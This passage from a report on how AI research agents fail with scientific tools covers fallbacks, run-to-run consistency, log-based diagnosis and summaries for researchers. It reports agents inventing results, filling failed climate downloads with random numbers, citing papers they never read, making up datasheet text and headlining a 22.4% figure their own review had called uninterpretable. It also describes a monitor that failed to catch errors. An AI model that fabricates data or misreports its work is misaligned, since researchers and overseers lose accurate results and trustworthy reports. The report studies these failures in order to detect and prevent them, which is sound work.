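An automatic monitor did not help much either. It blocked an answer after repeated tool errors or if the answer contained a number found in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, it blocked 186 answers on tasks that the stricter check could score. In a matching run without the monitor, the model got 54% of those tasks wrong, compared with 70% of all tasks, so blocking the same number of answers at random would have caught more errors. One reason is that the monitor flagged list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported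 values.

The harness records every call, so its log is more informative than the text of the answer. If the agent must cite a specific call by number for each value it reports, a short program can check that the call ran, that it succeeded and that its result contains the value. This check wouldn't show that the value answers the question, but it would catch an agent citing a call it never made.

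#### Invented results in whole research projects

Longer projects give an agent more opportunities to claim work it didn't do. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight combinations of model and harness each carried out 100 research tasks, from the first idea to a written report. An AI judge then compared each report with the code, logs and data behind it.

The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 with Claude Sonnet 5, and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. In 60.5% of all runs, it found claims that it could not trace to anything the agent had executed. The broader group of unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. Stronger models therefore seem to invent results less often but still describe work they didn't do.

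These figures cover every cause, so they don't show how often an agent invents something because a tool has failed. They also depend on the judge, whose agreement with human experts was 0.75 over all types of failure together, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge may be less reliable for some types than for others.

Agents often reported conclusions based on evidence that their own reviews had found inadequate. In 82.5% of runs, the agent's review found a critical problem, but the agent reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent compared ways of forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, and found that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had learned almost nothing, so the comparison meant little. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its review, yet put the 22.4% figure at the start of its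 abstract.

Fei and colleagues suggest that the software reject such a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This would probably help most when the agent has already written down the problem, because the software then only has to act on it.

### When a fallback is acceptable

Using a substitute can be reasonable when a lookup fails. The Alexandria agent of Pires and colleagues found no stored band gap for Sr2ZnP2, so it ran a trained predictor, which gave 1.63 eV. A later calculation gave 1.50 eV. The 0.13 eV difference is smaller than the predictor's average error of 0.17 eV.

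The same calculation gave a direct gap of 1.64 eV. The direct gap is the smallest energy that lifts an electron into an empty state without changing its momentum, and it matters for solar cells because light is absorbed most strongly through such transitions. The prediction is very close to 1.64 eV, but that may be a coincidence, since the predictor estimates the ordinary band gap.

Whether 1.63 eV is good enough depends on the question. If 0.17 eV is the mean absolute error and errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation is 0.17 × √(π/2), or about 0.21 eV. The true gap then has about a 96% chance of being below 2.0 eV, but only about a 79% chance of being below 1.8 eV. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent needs to be at least 90% sure, so it could confirm that the gap is below 2.0 eV but not that it is below 1.8 eV.

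Invented sensor readings don't allow this kind of calculation because they have no known relation to the real ones. The cases in this table differ mainly in that respect:

| Missing | Substitute | Does it carry information about what was missing? | Is its error known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored band gap of Sr2ZnP2 | Trained predictor | Yes | Yes, 0.17 eV on average |
| One setup of a climate model | Another setup | Some | Not reported |
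| Spectra of protein samples | Simulated amounts | No | No |
| Rows of sensor readings | Invented rows | No | No |

The climate case appears in *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group runs for Earth science. An agent was analysing an ensemble, a set of climate simulations that researchers evaluate together. It lost access to a high-resolution setup of one model, used a different setup and recorded the change in its log. The log was accurate, but the ensemble no longer represented the same thing, and someone who read only the results would not have known.

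Kuznetsov and colleagues distinguish this from substituting another run of the same model in the same setup, which can be statistically harmless. They argue that in both cases the agent should declare the substitution and follow a policy set in advance. This is a good rule for other sciences too, since a measurement of a crystal may be interchangeable with another measurement of the same crystal, but not with one of a different crystal that has the same formula.

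In worse incidents, agents responded to a failed download by filling variables that should have held climate data with random numbers. The result had the form of a real dataset, so later steps could run on it without an error. The group's checking software now triggers a hard stop when this happens or when an agent cites a paper that was in none of its sources. The researchers developed these checks in response to incidents they saw, but they don't report how often the incidents occurred.

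A tool that can't reach its source should return an explicit failure, never stand-in data. Even a download marked "successful" may be incomplete, so Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that each delivery include a list of what the agent requested, what it received and what the service left out. They also want agents to be allowed to answer "unknown", because an agent that has to give a number will give one even when it lacks the evidence.

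A fallback is acceptable if the substitute is informative about the missing quantity, its error is small enough for the decision at hand, and the researcher hasn't ruled it out. If a researcher asks for a measured band gap, for example, a predicted one doesn't answer the question, though the agent can offer it while stating that it found no measurement. The agent also has to name any substitute next to the result, because a remark in a log or a closing section is easy to miss.

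Developers can settle many of these choices before the agent runs. An invented policy for a laboratory might look like this:

```
band gap not stored    → run the predictor; report value, source and typical error
predictor unavailable  → search the literature; cite the paper
calculation stopped    → rerun once with more steps; then ask a person
raw spectra missing    → stop; list the missing files
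```

The harness can enforce the last line by checking for the files before the analysis starts, so the model isn't left to either stop or make something up.

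## What the failures do to the trustworthiness of research answers

How far a researcher can trust an agent's answers depends on how often the agent fails, which questions it fails on, how it records the failures, and whether the researcher can see them.

### A screening example

Suppose a researcher asks an agent which of 1,000 compounds block a certain enzyme, according to a database of published tests. A compound that blocks it is a hit. Of these compounds, 800 are well documented, and 5% of those are hits. The other 200 belong to a new chemical class, and 20% of those are hits.

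The lookup always gives the right answer when it works, but it fails for 2% of the well-documented compounds and 60% of the new ones, perhaps because the database files new compounds under provisional names. Within each group, lookups fail as often for hits as for other compounds.

| | Well documented | New class | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Failed lookups | 16 | 120 | 136 |
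| Hits found | about 39 | 16 | about 55 |
| True hit rate | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Hit rate if a failure counts as "no" | 4.9% | 8% | 5.5% |
| Hit rate if a failure counts as "unknown" | 5% | 20% | 6.4% |

If the agent records each failure as "no", it finds about 55 of the 80 hits, and the new class appears to have a hit rate of 8%. The researcher might then drop the most promising compounds in the set. Overall accuracy is still 97.5%, because only about 25 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Hits are rare, so even an agent that always answered "no" would be right 92% of the time.

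If the agent records failures as "unknown", the hit rate among the 80 new compounds that have an answer stays at 20%. The researcher can also see that 120 compounds in this class remain unchecked and probably include about 24 hits. But a test that counts "unknown" as wrong would score this agent at only 86.4%, below the misleading agent.

The overall rate of 6.4% is too low even with accurate records, because the new class makes up a smaller share of the answered compounds than of the full set. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the full set corrects this, giving 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

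The same number of failures would do less damage if they were spread evenly. If the 136 failures fell at random across all 1,000 compounds, the agent would find about 69 hits. Even if failures counted as "no", the new class would appear to have a hit rate of 17%.

The "unknown" label preserves the 20% hit rate only because failures don't depend on whether a compound is a hit. Suppose heavily tested compounds have long records that time out, so that lookups in the new class fail for 80% of hits and 55% of other compounds. There are still 120 failures, but the 80 answered compounds now include only 8 hits, a rate of 10%. The researcher could detect this only by looking up some of the failed compounds another way.

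Failures cluster in real systems too. *Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (Liao and Li, 2026) describes a service that estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from a written description. The service declined 3.6% of 11,857 queries, and most of the declined queries were about foreign meals. Its accuracy on the queries it answered is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a study of foreign diets.

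In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat (2026) argues that plausible but incorrect results may be more dangerous in research than obvious failures. The screening example supports this, because the researcher can follow up an "unknown" but has no reason to question a "no".

### The same question on another day

An agent may answer a question one day and decline it the next. For cuprous oxide, it might give the predictor's band gap on Monday, but if the predictor's server is down on Tuesday, it might report that no band gap is available. The answer can also change because the database has a new release or because the model, by chance, takes different steps.

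Models usually choose their words partly at random, and small numerical differences can also change what an agent does. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested an agent that inspects blood-cell data and selects marker genes. Rounding the tool's scores to a less precise number format changed the agent's actions or selections in 9 of 30 pairs of runs, while repeating the run without rounding changed none. In a larger set of 1,080 repeated pairs, both runs finished in 1,068, and the two runs agreed in all of those.

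Agreement is lower in more open tasks:

- In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), an agent corrected the descriptions attached to biomedical datasets. It gave the same answer in all three runs for 93.5% of 28,257 fields, compared with 88.4% for a baseline method.
- In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), a finance study, agents analysed identical data three times. With the three strongest models, all three runs reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases.
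- In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, two agents that had solved a problem once solved it again in 70% of further attempts. The random noise in the data also changed between attempts, which may explain some of the failures.

A model can produce nearly the same totals in two runs while changing some of its individual answers. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice which of 1,131 papers to keep for a literature review. Of the 316 papers that belonged in the review, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262, but 29 were kept in only one of the two runs. Keeping every paper that passed at least once would have raised the number found to 276. Both runs missed the other 40, so repeating a run can't reveal all its errors.

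The sources an agent cites can vary between runs even more than its conclusions. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. They compared the reports using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The median was 0.12 for the names and terms mentioned and just over 0.01 for the web addresses cited. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share only one or two. The study tested one question on one system, and different addresses can lead to the same evidence, but a researcher who reruns such a query shouldn't expect the same references.

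#### Accuracy and consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each of a set of general-assistant and customer-service tasks. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It was low across all models, including the newest, and had improved much less than accuracy.

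Two agents can both be right 80% of the time but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same 80 of 100 questions, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of solving each question, its consistency is 0.36. A researcher can learn which questions not to ask the first agent, but any answer from the second may be wrong. Repeating a question helps expose the second agent's errors but not the first's.

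Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times on each of 19 tasks, mostly office work such as scheduling. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. The models usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments. Yagubyan found that these variations did little harm, but that may not hold in chemistry, where changing one character in an argument can specify a different molecule.

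#### When the database or server changes

A new database release can change results even if nothing else changes. *Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (2026) examines HMMER, a program that compares proteins with a database of known protein families. For each match, HMMER prints an E-value, which is roughly the number of equally good matches to expect by chance. The E-value grows with the number of families in the database. A new release changed 9,083 of 9,094 output lines for one bacterial genome. Suppose an agent accepts matches with an E-value below 0.01. It would accept a match at 0.0095, but if the database grew by 10%, the same match would have an E-value of about 0.0105 and the agent would no longer report it.

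Other changes are milder. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a program that picks out new topics in PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical records. After updates to the database, the unchanged program chose the same twenty topics but put eight of them in different positions.

Changes to the server that runs the model are harder to notice. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 values right in each of three rounds, while Qwen3.6-27B got 23, 19 and 15. With reasoning switched off, Qwen got 25, 24 and 24, so much of the instability came from the software serving the model. Later, a change to the server stopped Qwen from making proper calls to tools with long descriptions, although every request still returned a success code.

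Pinning the data, so that the agent always uses the same release, removes much of this variation. In an analysis of people's diets, Liao and Li's service returned identical results across models and repeated runs when the data was pinned. Results based on the open web remained unstable. But an agent using pinned data also misses corrections in later releases, so a researcher should rerun important questions on the new release and compare the answers.

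A fixed analysis program helps in the same way. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis of light emitted by a semiconductor four times on each of four platforms. Their own platform, where the model only chooses a tool and its settings, gave identical results each time. The three commercial models, which wrote their own analysis code, gave varying results or failed. Identical results can still be wrong, because a fixed program repeats any mistake in it.

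### When every call works

An agent may use results poorly even when every call works. The most detailed evidence comes from Corral, a set of test environments for scientific agents. An early Corral study, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, covered four areas of chemistry and materials science. Success depended heavily on how well the tools matched the task, and it hardly mattered whether the agent wrote out its reasoning between calls or used a plain tool-calling loop.

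The study measured this match by converting text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and comparing the lists. That is a sensible start, but it can't show whether a tool has the data. For example, a band-gap lookup closely matches a question about the band gap of a hypothetical compound, even though the database has no record of that compound.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, extended Corral to eight areas and more than 25,000 runs with three models. They estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in success that their statistical model could explain:

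| Factor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Model's reasoning ability in the area | 41.4% |
| Task area and scope | 30.1% |
| Type of agent loop | 1.5% |
| Length of tool descriptions | 0.1% |

Each area came with tools made for it, so these figures don't show how much harm poorly matched tools would do. The researchers conclude that better software around the model can't fix the reasoning problems by itself, but they tested only two simple loops. Neither loop repaired badly formatted replies, which affected 41% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of the gap between models may come from formatting. Software can help a great deal with mechanical faults like these, as Dip and colleagues' check of filter names showed.

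#### Evidence that agents ignored

Ríos-García and colleagues also had a model label the steps in a sample of runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). In 68% of these runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it made a claim it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It called a tool that lists molecules with a given formula and received 20 candidates, including the right one. It then guessed structures one by one without going back to the list. In another run, the model proposed a compound whose simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. It wrote that this ruled the compound out, but later blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the compound.

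The 68% includes every run in which the agent ignored at least one result, and some results don't matter much, so it is not an error rate. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82% of runs) than in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), although they did better on the workflows. The labels seem fairly reliable, since they agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time in a sample of 25 runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use evidence better.

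Agents also had difficulty repeating their successes on the harder tasks. When they had to identify a molecule from its spectra or work out which ions were in a solution, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent with a 50% chance on each attempt would succeed five times in a row about 3% of the time.

### Tool, harness or model?

When an answer is wrong, a researcher or developer can usually find the cause by working through the call log:

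1. Find the call that should have supplied the answer. If there is none, check whether the harness offered the tool and allowed calls. If it did, the model is at fault.
2. Compare the arguments with the question. If they are wrong, the model is at fault unless the tool's description misled it.
3. Look up the same record directly in the source. If the source has information that the result lacks, the fault is in the API or the wrapper.
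4. If the result was complete and correct, the model misread or ignored it.

Singh and colleagues' audit has examples of the last two. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, offers sequence searches through its API, but the ToolUniverse wrapper leaves them out. The tool for KEGG, a database of biological pathways, returned a correct rule for deciding whether an organism has a complete pathway. The rule requires every step but allows alternative genes for some of them. The agent handled the alternatives correctly but misapplied the requirement for every step.

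In the screening example, the wrapper caused the false "no" if it caught a lookup timeout and returned an empty list. If it returned an error and the agent wrote "no" anyway, the model caused it. When both contributed, rerunning the question with a corrected tool result shows whether fixing the tool would be enough.

Ye and Lin automated this kind of diagnosis with fixed rules. Their program attributes an error to a tool only if the tool returned wrong content. It attributes all other errors to the model's reasoning, whether the model chose the wrong tool or none, left out a condition such as the supply voltage, or skipped a cross-check. The program agreed with a human reviewer on 24 of 27 runs, but 21 of the 27 had no problem, and it caught only three of the six that did.

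Two categories are also too few. During development, Qwen gave correct values for every claim without opening a datasheet and made up the source text. Under Ye and Lin's rules, calling no tool is a reasoning error, but the cause here was a harness setting that forced the reply into a fixed format from its first word, so the model could not start a tool call. These answers would have passed a test of accuracy alone, and the problem was visible only in the log.

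A log can look normal even when the agent read the wrong source. In 100 runs, Ye and Lin made the tools return either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. Claude and GPT-5.1 mostly gave no answer, but they answered eight times and were wrong each time. Six of those answers accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet. The log therefore needs to record which document the agent read as well as which call it made.

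### What the researcher should be shown

Few researchers will read a log with hundreds of calls, so the agent should put a short summary next to the answer and link it to the full log. For the screening example, it could be:

```
Answer:        55 hits among the 864 compounds checked
Not checked:   136 (16 well documented, 120 new class)
Hit rate:      5% well documented, 20% new class (checked only)
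Source:        assay database, release 37, read 4 December 2026
Failed calls:  136 lookups, each retried twice; no second source tried
Substitutes:   none
Full log:      1,272 calls with arguments and results
```

The harness should fill in the counts from its own records, because a model may report calls it never made, and misleading tool output can also fool a second model that checks the answer.

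Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, recommend documenting the sources, database versions, settings and program output behind each result. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) proposes that workflow software also store a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each downloaded file, but lists this as an open problem. Sometimes the information needed for these records isn't available. Singh and colleagues found that the API of InterPro, a protein database, doesn't show whether its matches come from version 5 or 6 of the analysis software.

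The summary should also report coverage alongside accuracy, as Liao and Li do. Their service answered 96.4% of the meal queries, and 84.6% of those answers were within 7.5 grams of the reference. In the best published result for GPT-4o, it answered 99.2% of queries, and 66.8% of those answers were within 7.5 grams. Multiplying coverage by accuracy shows that the service gave an acceptable answer to 81.6% of all queries and GPT-4o to 66.3%, so the service's lead doesn't come from declining more often. Where failures may cluster, as in the new class of compounds, the agent should report coverage for each group.

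### Is checking worth the time?

Checking an agent's answers can use up the time the agent saves. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, whose most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking answers.

The time saved varies widely between tasks. Adamidis and colleagues report that their tools cut two analyses to minutes, one from about two weeks and the other from about two days. These are the developers' own figures from a small group of users, but large savings are plausible because a researcher can validate a fixed program once and then check each result quickly. In *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, a model saved no time in checking the statistics of 19 papers. The median time was 407 seconds with the model and 374 seconds by hand, a difference that could be due to chance.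 The model also failed to read one long manuscript in some runs but not in others.

Marking failed lookups can reduce the number of answers a researcher has to check. Suppose it takes five minutes to look up one compound by hand, or about 83 hours for all 1,000. If the agent marks its 136 failed lookups, the researcher can look those up in about 11 hours. If it records them as "no", the researcher can't tell them apart from true negatives and would have to check all 945 "no" answers, which would take about 79 hours.

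The researcher should also check some of the answers that look fine. If a random sample of 30 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 10% (with 95% confidence). In this example, sampling each group separately is best, because a random 30 of the 864 answered compounds would include only about three from the new class. Checking 30 from each group would take another five hours, for a total of about 16 hours instead of 83.
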